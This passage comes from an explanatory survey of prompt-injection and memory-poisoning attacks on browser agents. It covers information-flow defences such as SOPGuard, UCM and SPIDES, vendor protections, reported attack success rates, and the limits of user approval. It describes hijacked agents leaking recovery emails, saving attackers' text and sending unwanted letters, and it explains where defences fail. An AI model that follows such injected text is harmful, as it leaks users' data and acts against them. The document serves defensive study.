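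Asking before saving lets the user refuse, but people approve routine questions without much thought. Dash and colleagues tested attacks that stay inactive until the user gives an ordinary "yes", then use that answer as permission to save. The agents saved the attacker's text in 67.89% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.00% on Hermes. A separate confirmation that shows the exact entry and its source should resist these attacks better than accepting a "yes" from elsewhere in the conversation. The user might still approve an attacker's plausible telephone number, and a forged request would bypass the confirmation unless the server required it.

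Making memory entries expire limits how long a bad one can do harm, and the evidence suggests that agents need a set deadline because bad entries don't reliably lose their influence on their own. When *MemHarmBench* inserted four unrelated sessions between planting and use, the share of retained rules that Claude Code followed fell only from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *MemoryDojo*, planted text lost influence over time in four of the five memory systems, but in the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

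A large store of harmless memories also diluted the attack in *MemoryDojo*. After about 50 earlier conversations, planted text affected at most 5.32% of later tasks, and none in Letta. These tests used simulated office, travel and banking tools, so the rates may not apply to browsing. Deleting memories after a set time would work more reliably than dilution, provided copying an entry did not reset its deadline. It would also delete things users want to keep, which is a reason to delete facts from web pages sooner than preferences users have stated themselves.

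If memory were separated by site, the agent would use memories from one site only for tasks on that site. This would stop the shopping page in the study by Zou and colleagues from causing a post on Reddit. Restricting the agent's access to one site at a time would not stop the attack, because it enters memory while the agent is allowed on the shop and acts once the agent is allowed on Reddit. However, separation has a serious drawback, since a user may well want the agent to use their shopping interests when it looks for games. It also gives no protection when the attacker plants the memory through the same forum that the later task involves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, in which some agents carried chat history between tabs, suggest that developers have often chosen convenience over this kind of separation.

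User review is most useful for cleaning up after someone has noticed a problem. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. An entry that praises an unfamiliar company might stand out, but a ten-digit telephone number would not. ChatGPT's memory summary also may not include every detail its memory can draw on, according to AI Toolbox, a vendor's guide that checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026.

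To remove information from ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to remove it from other places such as files and connected apps. Deleting only the chat may leave the memory behind. A user who deletes only the saved memory of the false telephone number could still receive the number from an old conversation.

The other remedies would be easier to apply if agents saved less. An agent rarely needs to remember a bank's telephone number, because it can look the number up on the bank's own site each time. The same applies to a supplier's payment details or the address of a login page, which are convenient to store but harmful if wrong. Preferences such as a favourite airline are better suited to memory, because they are harder to look up and less harmful when wrong.

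## Defences that track where data came from and where it may go

Recording the source of each memory is one use of information-flow control, a broader technique in which software labels data by its source and permitted readers, then blocks actions that would violate those labels. The technique is much older than language models. Zverev and colleagues cite a 1976 paper on it by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning.

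*Flowsh* (2026), a paper that applies the technique to AI agents, describes software that labels the data an agent takes in, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks each action against a policy before the action runs. The checks happen outside the model, which can only propose actions. A hostile forum comment may still lead the model to propose posting the user's booking number, but the software can refuse to carry it out. Unlike a detector, the software doesn't have to recognise the comment as hostile, because it relies on a label showing that a stranger wrote it.

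When an agent combines data from two sources, the result needs a label at least as strict as both. A summary of one public and one secret document is secret, and a decision based partly on untrusted text is untrusted. *Flowsh* formalizes this by requiring the labels to form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. That bound becomes the label of the combined data.

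Many of these defences also divide the work between two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, which is read instead by a quarantined model that can't act. Developers first applied both ideas to agents whose tools have a fixed purpose, such as sending an email. Browser agents are harder to protect because pages mix text from many people and clicks have unpredictable effects.

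### SOPGuard and the origin of each piece of text

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, one of the agentic browsers that had leaked data in their SOPBench tests. SOPGuard applies the same-origin policy to the agent, which is relevant when, for example, the agent reads a hotel booking in the user's webmail and then writes a comment in a forum thread.

SOPGuard first labels the email. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin. It then applies the same label to anything the agent derives from that text. If the agent works out from the booking that the hotel costs €90 a night, that figure gets the webmail label even if it doesn't appear in the email. Text that draws on several sites gets all their labels.

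When the agent is about to type its comment, SOPGuard compares the comment's labels with the forum's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and shows a pop-up that names the origins and lets the user approve or deny the transfer. If the user approves, the transfer is equivalent to the user copying and pasting by hand.

Propagating labels to new text is the hard step. SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which stored items it used to write the text, and applies only those items' labels. The safest rule would apply the labels of every page the agent has read, but once the agent had opened the mailbox, every forum comment would trigger a warning. SOPGuard's method reduces these false alarms but makes the check depend on the model's judgement again. If the model uses an email in a forum comment but omits it from its list, the comment gets no webmail label and SOPGuard lets it through.

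Wang and colleagues compared the set of origins each model predicted with the correct set, dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. The researchers also tried to mislead the model about its sources with hostile text. Hand-written versions hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically revised versions raised it slightly. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible.

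In the ordinary SOPBench tests, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00, both with planted text and in the embedded-frame test where BrowserOS had leaked data every time. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Task success did not differ significantly on any of four benchmarks, but each comparison had only five runs, so the tests could have missed a small drop.

Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the 0.00 shows that SOPGuard interrupted the transfers, regardless of how well users judge the warnings. SOPGuard also has nothing to compare when private information comes from the user's own request, such as a medical question typed to the agent.

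### Two cases that the origin rule gets wrong

In October 2026, Zverev and colleagues argued that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users of browser agents. They illustrated both claims with cases from MicroNet, a set of imitation websites they built for testing, and ran each case five times with each of five models.

One task used to show that the policy is not necessary has the agent check whether a deal site's discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent must copy the product's name from one site into a shopping search engine on another. This transfer is harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in every run, 33 times in total.

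The other case shows that the policy is not enough. A hostile direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. The hostile Instagram message in the Trail of Bits demonstration exploited the same gap.

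The second case is the more serious objection, because asking the user about transfers to other origins would not have kept the recovery address private. In the first case, the user only has to click on an unnecessary pop-up, and Wang and colleagues chose to ask about transfers between sites because some are legitimate.

### Checking requests and masking strangers' text

Two other defences make distinctions within a single site. CELLMATE, a browser extension by Meng and colleagues, checks web requests against a task's policies. It checks requests instead of clicks because the same screen coordinates can mean different things on different pages, while a request to add a login key to a GitLab account has a clear meaning. Rules about the agent's own commands are also easy to get around. When the researchers barred an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it got there through a search engine.

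The CELLMATE paper reports a test on two GitLab tasks in which 12 scripts replaced the agent, each carrying out one attack as a fully hijacked agent would. CELLMATE blocked all 12 and added 7.25% to 15% to page-loading times. Every script needed an action outside the task's policy, so the test shows that the blocking works, but not how often an attacker could do harm with permitted actions. CELLMATE does not track whether untrusted text influenced a request, so if a user asks the agent to update their profile, a policy that allows profile edits would also allow an edit suggested by a hostile message.

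*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, UCM, that keeps injected instructions away from the model that acts. It replaces reviews, comments and other text that a site's owner can't vouch for with named placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a short list. An answer such as "4" or "true" can't contain an instruction to visit another site.

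This restriction also excludes some ordinary tasks. An agent can learn whether a review is positive, but not what feature a forum member is requesting, because that answer needs free text. In tests on GitLab, UCM could give the agent such text if the user first read and approved it. On ten websites that the researchers built, UCM preserved the agents' success rate but raised the typical cost of a task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84.

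### How SPIDES labels pages and limits actions

SPIDES, the defence by Zverev and colleagues, combines masking with rules about where data may go. Each page element has two labels, (*i*, *r*). The integrity label *i* is Trusted if the site's operator can vouch for the content and Untrusted otherwise. The reader label *r* is the set of parties who may receive the content, such as the user or particular web origins. Content that everyone may receive is Public. Operators write the labels into the page's code, and an unlabelled element takes the labels of the nearest labelled element that contains it.

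The agent's context, meaning everything its main model has seen during the task, has labels too, written (*I*, *R*). It starts as (Trusted, Public). SPIDES hides an element behind a numbered placeholder if showing it would make the context's labels stricter:

hide if (*I* = Trusted and *i* = Untrusted) or *R* ⊄ *r*

The first condition hides untrusted text from a context that is still trusted. The second hides an element if anyone who is allowed to receive everything already in the context is not allowed to receive that element.

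The agent can put a placeholder into a form without seeing the contents. It can also send the placeholder to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another placeholder. If the agent needs the contents to make a decision, it can reveal them, but the context then takes on the element's restrictions for the rest of the task. *I* becomes Untrusted if *i* was, and *R* shrinks to *R* ∩ *r*, the readers common to both sets.

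Two rules then apply when the agent acts on an element at origin *d* with input labelled (*J*, *S*).

- **Trusted action:** *I* = Trusted and *J* = Trusted. No untrusted text has influenced the agent's decision or the input.
- **Permitted flow:** *d* ∈ *R* ∩ *S*. The destination may receive everything in the context and everything in the input.

Actions that could do more harm must meet a stricter condition. SPIDES assumes that users have accounts only on a list of sites they trust, so a click on one of those sites must meet the stricter condition because it might use the account.

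| Action | On a site the user trusts | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the page | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Typing without submitting, or choosing an option | Either rule is enough | Either rule is enough |
| Clicking, opening an address, or submitting a form | Must be a trusted action | Either rule is enough |
| Running code | Always blocked | Always blocked |

If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user, except that it always blocks code. In the recovery-address case, the permitted-flow rule let the agent type the address into the public profile because both were on the same origin. SPIDES prevented the leak at the next step, when the agent had to press a button to save the change and its context was already untrusted. This defence relies on the site having such a button, because Zverev and colleagues assume that filling in a form has no serious effect until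 someone submits it. Some pages, however, save text as the user types.

Because either rule is enough, an agent that no untrusted text has influenced may send private data to a site that is not among the permitted readers. This exception, known as robust declassification, lets the agent make transfers that the user wants without asking each time, but it also lets through the agent's own mistakes. In the *AgentTell* experiments, agents revealed private facts by choosing one registration option over another, with no attacker involved. An agent could do the same under SPIDES as long as its context remained trusted.

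### A price, a review and a saved card

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a product page at shop.com that shows a price of £79, a customer review containing a hostile instruction, and the last digits of the user's saved card.

The price is labelled (Trusted, Public), so the agent sees it. The review is labelled (Untrusted, Public), and SPIDES hides it because the context is still trusted. The card is labelled (Trusted, {user, shop.com}). The shop vouches for it, but SPIDES hides it because only the user and shop.com may receive the card, and the context may still go to anyone.

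Whether the agent may take its next action depends on what that action would reveal. The table shows how the rules apply to three actions, assuming that the user trusts the shop.

| Revealed so far | Context | Press the shop's buy button | Type the card details into the shop's form | Type the card details into another site's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (Trusted, Public) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
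| The card | (Trusted, {user, shop.com}) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card and the review | (Untrusted, {user, shop.com}) | Ask the user | Allowed | Ask the user |

The hostile instruction can influence the agent only after the agent reveals the review. From then on, the agent needs approval to buy anything or to send the card details elsewhere. It can still type the card details into the shop's own form, because shop.com is a permitted reader.

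In the last column of the first two rows, the agent may type card details into a different site without asking, under the exception for decisions that no attacker has influenced. This looks lax, but in practice the agent would probably have to reveal some of an unfamiliar site's text to find the right box, which would make the context untrusted.

Because SPIDES reacts to the source of the review rather than its content, a user who asks the agent to buy the product only if the latest review is favourable will have to approve the purchase even when the review is honest. If the user only wants a summary of the reviews, the quarantined model can write one without affecting the agent's context.

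### The MicroNet test

MicroNet has 28 linked sites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with labels for every element on the sites the user trusts. Zverev and colleagues wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. They also wrote 56 attacks, half meant to leak private data and half to cause an unwanted action.

The test assumes a very strong attacker. In the 50 attacks that use instructions, if the hostile text reached the agent's main model, the test software replaced the model's response with actions that carry out the attack. The results therefore show what each defence allows once a model follows the attacker's instructions, but give little evidence of how often a model would follow them. In the other six attacks, which plant false data, the test software left the models' responses unchanged.

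The table gives ranges across five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. The completion rates for all but SPIDES and the overall attack rate without a defence come from combining the paper's results for different kinds of task and attack.

| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Attacks using instructions | Attacks using false data | Tasks completed |
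|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43.3–63.3% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

UCM's overall rate is low mainly because MicroNet has few attacks of the kind UCM can't stop. With equal numbers of both kinds, the rate would have been about 22% to 32%.

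With three of the models, SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. With Claude Opus 5.5 it completed about 9 points more, and with Opus 5 it completed nearly the same number. With these last two models, the provider's safety filters sometimes blocked the undefended agent when it received login details or phishing messages. Masking helped by keeping some of that material out of the main model's input.

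SPIDES asked the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard asks less partly because it ignores everything that happens within one origin. When Zverev and colleagues made the other defences ask whenever the same level of protection required it, and allowed at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model.

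Many of the requests arise because the agent needs to read what SPIDES hides. Depending on the model, agents revealed an average of 1.10 to 2.73 placeholders per task. The extra model calls brought the estimated cost of SPIDES to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task, about twice that of an undefended agent.

### False data in place of instructions

UCM's results show that an attacker doesn't need to give the agent instructions. *SPA* (2026), another paper on information-flow control, gives the example of an agent that follows the user's plan exactly but sends a transfer to a bank account supplied by the attacker. In memory poisoning, a false fact takes effect in a later session, but here it takes effect during the same task in which the agent reads it.

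Choi and colleagues, who showed that a product review can pass for a list of page buttons, formally distinguish instruction attacks from data attacks. They divide an agent's input into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*, and the attacker can write only in *U*. In an instruction attack, the model treats the attacker's text as part of *I*. In a data attack, it treats the text as part of *T*, for example by accepting a forged sender's name as one that the email service supplied. Defences that separate instructions from data protect *I* but don't separate *T* from *U*. In simulated agent tasks with leading defences, instruction attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, and data attacks up to 50.0%.

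False data can also defeat an agent that plans everything in advance. Some defences have the model write its whole plan before it opens any page, so that nothing on a page can add a step. But web tasks need conditions, such as paying an invoice if the supplier's page shows it as due. An attacker who can change what the page appears to show can choose which branch the agent follows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 such attacks. They succeeded 90.5% of the time against an agent with no fixed plan, and almost as often (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA, which commits to a plan with branches.

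COBRA gives each branch a list of permitted destinations and values before the agent sees any page, and enforces the list with a modified version of CELLMATE's request checker. It asks the user for any important value, such as an account number, that the task needs and no trusted source supplies. COBRA blocked every attack in its developers' own benchmark and kept 97% of normal task completion. It does not check whether a condition is true, so an attacker could still trigger a payment at the wrong time, but only to a recipient and for an amount that the plan allows. The authority envelope gate similarly compares a request with the user's task.

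Typed answers protect less well against false data than against injected instructions. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". UCM masks the project names, so the agent asks the quarantined model about each one in turn. If an attacker has planted a project whose name misleads the quarantined model into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. The attacker would have to guess the user's task in advance. The researchers suggest checking all the names before acting and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering.

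SPIDES stopped all six false-data attacks in MicroNet because, after revealing an untrusted value, the agent needs approval for its next actions. But the approval request doesn't show whether the value is false. In the test, another model refused the request if it found that the attacker's data had influenced the action. A person might have no way to tell whether an unfamiliar account number is false.

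### Who supplies the labels

SPIDES offers little protection on a site whose operator has labelled nothing. If the user trusts the site, SPIDES treats everything on it as (Trusted, Public). A hostile review on a shop's site then reaches the agent as though the shop had written it, and SPIDES lets the agent send the contents of private messages anywhere.

Leaving the site off the trusted list does not solve this, because SPIDES then treats all its content as public as well as untrusted, on the assumption that the user has no account there. If the user's webmail site is unlisted, an agent working in the mailbox could send its contents to any site without breaking the permitted-flow rule. SPIDES therefore protects a signed-in session only if the user has listed the site and its operator has labelled it correctly. Reputation databases could provide a starting list, but a site with a good reputation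 may still have no labels.

Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which they say sites already commonly provide, but *Building Browser Agents* found that information incomplete on many sites. UCM needs less from operators because it has no reader labels. Nikolić and colleagues covered all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with 15 to 30 rules per site. They point out that 3,000 domains receive half of all web traffic, so a modest number of operators could protect a lot of browsing.

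A model can also write the rules. To keep hostile text from influencing it, Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from each page and showed the model only the structure. It found every type of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of the types on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. The guarantee no longer held when the researchers deliberately left a single hostile GitLab field unmasked. Attacks then succeeded about 6% of the time, compared with 17% for an undefended agent and 8% for one with only a written warning, though the uncertainties are large enough that the differences between these rates could be much smaller or larger.

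Even correct labels can be too coarse. SPIDES identifies readers by web origin, so it can't distinguish the one forum member who should receive a message from everyone else on the forum. It also labels the user's request as public, which leaves the medical question as exposed as it is under SOPGuard. The user could protect the question by putting it in a separate document, which can have its own list of readers.

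### Tests and approvals

SOPGuard, CELLMATE, UCM and SPIDES each stopped every attack in their developers' main tests, but such results may not carry over to other tests. SOPGuard's violation rate was 0.00 on SOPBench, but more than half the attacks in MicroNet succeeded against it. Both results can be correct because SOPBench contains only leaks between origins, while 26 of MicroNet's 56 attacks stay within one origin, and half aim at unwanted actions that SOPGuard was not meant to prevent. When Zingrillo and colleagues tried COBRA on four benchmarks by other teams, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. UCM preserved task success on its developers' sites, but in MicroNet it completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent did with every model.

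MicroNet covers more kinds of attack than SOPBench, but it also suits SPIDES because it supplies the complete labels that SPIDES needs and its designers knew what SPIDES could block. The sites and tasks are synthetic, and the agents read accessibility trees, so the test does not cover agents that use screenshots. A test by another team on sites with missing or outdated labels would give better evidence about everyday use.

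The MicroNet results also assume an ideal user. In the ordinary tasks, the simulated user approved every request, and in the attacks it refused every request that the attacker had influenced. SPIDES guarantees that such a request will reach the user, but the agent carries it out if the user approves it by mistake.

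## Protections that agent makers have shipped, and the limits of user approval

SPIDES requires websites to label their pages. Companies that sell browser agents can't wait for that, so their own protections work in the browser and the model, and often end by asking the user for approval. Some of these protections make an injection less likely to work, and others limit what the agent can reach, which helps even after an injection has worked.

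### How Chrome decides where its agent may go

In December 2025, Parker described a design for Chrome called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists of origins. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list but not click or type on them. It can do all three on pages from origins on the second list, and it can send what it has read only to those origins. Chrome doesn't send the model content from frames whose origins are on neither list, so an unrelated advertisement on a webmail page could not reach the model.

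If the user asks the agent only to find a hotel booking in the mailbox, the forum stays off both lists because it has nothing to do with that task. A hostile email therefore cannot make the agent post the booking number there.

The protection depends on how Chrome decides which origins are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how Chrome does this and how well the decision would withstand malicious input. Parker's account partly clears this up. The model that plans the agent's actions proposes an origin, and a separate gating function accepts or rejects it. For a new page, this function is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, a second model that judges whether a proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not unfiltered page text, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. It also checks pages that redirect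 the browser on their own.

Parker does not say how often the critic is wrong. A page can still affect the critic indirectly, because the planning model reads the page before making its proposal. An attacker would therefore want a destination that sounds like part of the task, much as Shapira and colleagues disguised hostile text as help with the user's request.

The critic checks the agent's other actions too. When it rejects one, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

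Because the lists consist of origins, they, like SOPGuard, cannot stop leaks within one site. They also let the booking number through when the user's own task involves both the mailbox and the forum.

Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the second list. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026.

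The design works less well when a task takes an unexpected turn. An agent comparing laptops may need a reviewer's personal site that nobody could have named at the start. The comparison is worse if the gate refuses that site, but a gate that accepts nearly everything protects very little. Parker says Google will adjust the gate to reduce unnecessary friction.

To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome lets its agent open an address the model wrote only if it is a known public one. This presumably also blocks some legitimate private links.

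### Blocked sites, signed-out agents and narrow summaries

Other makers have made different trade-offs. The table covers five protections.

| Protection | Harm it limits | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Origin lists in Chrome | Leaks to, and actions on, sites unrelated to the task | Some useful sites may be out of reach |
| Blocked site categories in Claude for Chrome | Theft and unwanted actions on the blocked sites | No help at all on those sites |
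| Signed-out operation in OpenAI's agent | Actions and leaks that need the user's accounts | No mailbox, orders or other personal pages |
| Page screening by Perplexity | Attacks that the classifier recognises | Interruptions on harmless pages |
| Fixed page summaries in Firefox | Leaks from other pages and all actions on websites | No form filling and no questions across tabs |

Claude for Chrome can't open certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Because the block doesn't depend on the model's judgement, even a completely hijacked agent can't make a transfer through a blocked bank. However, the block covers only listed sites, and a mailbox can be as useful to an attacker as a bank account because other services send password resets there. Hossen's imitation consent page, where agents gave an outsider access to billing data, wouldn't obviously belong to a sensitive category either.

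Claude for Chrome also asks for permission before it reads several tabs together. If users choose a broader setting, the extension displays a warning that begins "HIGH RISK: Claude can take most actions on the internet now." The level of protection therefore depends on the user's setting.

Chrome's agent checks a list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical sites, and asks the user before opening one. This restricts the user much less than blocking those sites would, but the protection depends on the user making the right decision.

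OpenAI's signed-out mode keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, which removes the authority that makes it a confused deputy. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't need those accounts, and suggests signing in only to the required sites when it does. A signed-out agent can't search the user's mailbox, but it can still give a false answer or disclose what the user typed in the request.

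This mode is less protective in practice because, in the Washington tests, Atlas's signed-in state was a persistent setting. If someone turned it on to have an email answered, it would still be on when they asked the agent to read a forum the next day.

Atlas also had a Watch Mode, which Fortune (2025) describes as helping users stay aware and in control while the agent worked on sensitive sites. Atlas has since closed, and OpenAI's other products may handle these modes differently.

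Of the five protections, Perplexity's page screening is the hardest to link to a specific benefit. Measured against BrowseSafe++, most of its classifier's flags were false alarms. Chrome runs a similar check on every page while the planning model works, and blocks actions that are based on content it classifies as an attack. Parker concedes that the check cannot flag everything.

Firefox's AI mode was the most restricted product in the Washington study. The model received nothing from a page until the user pressed the summary button. Firefox then displayed the whole prompt in the chat, so the user could see what the model had received. With Copilot, the researchers had to infer this from its answers.

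Hostile text on a page could still distort Firefox's summary of it, but the model could not open the user's mailbox or submit a form. The feature was safe in this respect because it lacked most of the abilities people want in a browser agent.

### What the makers' own tests found

Limits on an agent's reach would matter less if injections almost never worked. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made its biggest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection while coding, using a computer and browsing. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 0% of the time across 129 scenarios.

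In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Anthropic models, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. It also noted that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These results do not cover Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

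The security of cheaper models also matters, because an agent may call its model dozens of times in one task. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet in *MemHarmBench*, Claude Code running on this model often saved a seller's planted ranking rule, so a model that has become better at ignoring commands can still accept a suggestion about what to remember.

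Earlier figures show how much the results depend on the test. The table adds Opus 4.5 results from a November 2025 Anthropic post and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. It also adds Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card.

| Claude model | Test | Attempts or scenarios | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
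| Opus 4.5 | Browser extension, against Anthropic's adaptive attacker | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
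| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why no single number here should be quoted as the model's resistance to injection. No attack succeeded in one setting, while attacks usually succeeded in another. Neither setting was a browser, although operating a graphical interface is much closer to browsing than writing code is.

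Gray Swan's results were 33.6% after ten attempts for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% after fifteen for Opus 5. Unless both tests used the same attacks, some of that drop may come from the change of test. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is safer because both figures come from one test with the same number of attempts.

The browser results have a similar problem. The 1.4% came from an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, and it is comparable to the 0% for Opus 5 only if the attacker and the scenarios stayed the same.

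The benefit of safeguards also varies from one test to another. They cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser by more than four fifths, but cut those on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface by only about a quarter.

Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet. Real attackers don't draw their attacks at random from a maker's test set, so the true rate may be higher.

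Outside tests have produced much higher rates. In SOPBench, Comet leaked data in more than half of its runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and revised injections in BrowseSafe++ succeeded nearly a third of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. These tests used different attacks and did not test Opus 5, so they do not refute Anthropic's result, but they suggest waiting for outsiders to attack the newer models before relying on a reported success rate of zero.

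### From one attempt to many

The formula for false alarms over several pages also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63.4% after 100. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. A 1% success rate is therefore poor protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as a forum member who can post as many comments as the moderators allow.

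In Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, the success rate rose more slowly with repeated attempts than this formula predicts. A rate of 4.7% on the first attempt would give 38.2% after 10 independent attempts and 99.2% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate each would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the measured rate took 200 attempts to reach that level.

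The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attack always works in 5% of scenarios and never works in the rest. The success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100, because repeating the attack in the same scenario gives the same result. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and one where every attempt is independent, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can badly exaggerate the danger.

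Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who sees why one version failed can improve the next, so later attempts have a better chance than the first, as the revised injections in BrowseSafe++ did.

For an attack on many people, the average number of victims matters more than the chance of at least one. If 10,000 agents read a hostile comment and each has a 1% chance of following it, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes how much the actual number can vary. If all the agents run the same version of the same model, the comment may fail on nearly all of them or work on many at once.

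This gives makers a reason to update quickly. If a maker finds out about an injected text that works, it may stop working for every user as soon as the next day. Parker mentions Chrome's automatic updates as an advantage for this.

### What approval requires of the user

When other protections fail, the user's approval is often the only one left. Chrome's agent asks the user before opening a site listed as sensitive and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. OpenAI says it designed its agents to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

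Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that requests for confirmation often stopped their simple injections. But the researchers were testing for injections and knew what each page was trying to do. An ordinary user has to notice the request, understand what approving it would do, and refuse.

User approval can only help when the agent asks for it. Chrome identifies sensitive sites from a fixed list, but it has to detect consequential actions as they come up, and Parker says Google is still improving the accuracy of that detection on unusual cases. The request to use saved passwords doesn't appear on sites where the user is already signed in, which are the sites where an attacker can do the most harm.

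Some harmful steps, such as the revealing registration choices in *AgentTell*, look too minor for an agent to ask the user about. Fortune reported that soon after Atlas came out, one user showed that a page's buttons could contain hidden actions that copy text to the clipboard. An agent that asked before every click would prevent such steps, but it would be slower than doing the task by hand.

In OpenAI's own demonstration, the user's inbox contains an email from an attacker. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. A user could easily understand what the agent was about to do here, and anyone who read a confirmation request for the letter would refuse it.

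Hossen's attacks are harder to catch because approving an access review looks like the work the user asked for. A user who delegated the task may not know which of two similarly named accounts is the right one.

A confirmation written by the agent could also mislead the user, because the agent may repeat the attacker's explanation, as Hossen's agents did even after the gate had blocked their requests. Software outside the model should therefore take the recipient, account and amount from the pending action itself.

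Chrome sometimes asks the user to complete the final step, so the user sees the real payment page. This offers less protection when the page is genuine but the attacker has chosen what to buy or whom to pay.

### Warnings that people stop reading

Even a clear request doesn't protect a user who approves it out of habit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research from 2007 to 2010, including studies of browsers' phishing warnings and Windows prompts for extra privileges. They conclude that users don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts cause fatigue, which leads to less secure behaviour.

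That research predates browser agents, and agents' confirmation requests could work better or worse than phishing warnings. A phishing warning alerts people to a problem, whereas an agent usually asks them to confirm a step they wanted, so approval is the natural answer. But an agent can describe a specific payment to a specific recipient, which is easier to judge than a general warning about a website.

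As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how often people approve a harmful request from a browser agent. The nearest evidence is about how agents interpret a user's approval. Dash and colleagues found that agents often take an ordinary "yes" as permission to save an attacker's text. The SPIDES tests used a simulated user.

SPIDES makes an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack and that attack led to one request, users would see roughly one harmful request among 1,840. Approving every request without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so users would learn that reading them is a waste of effort.

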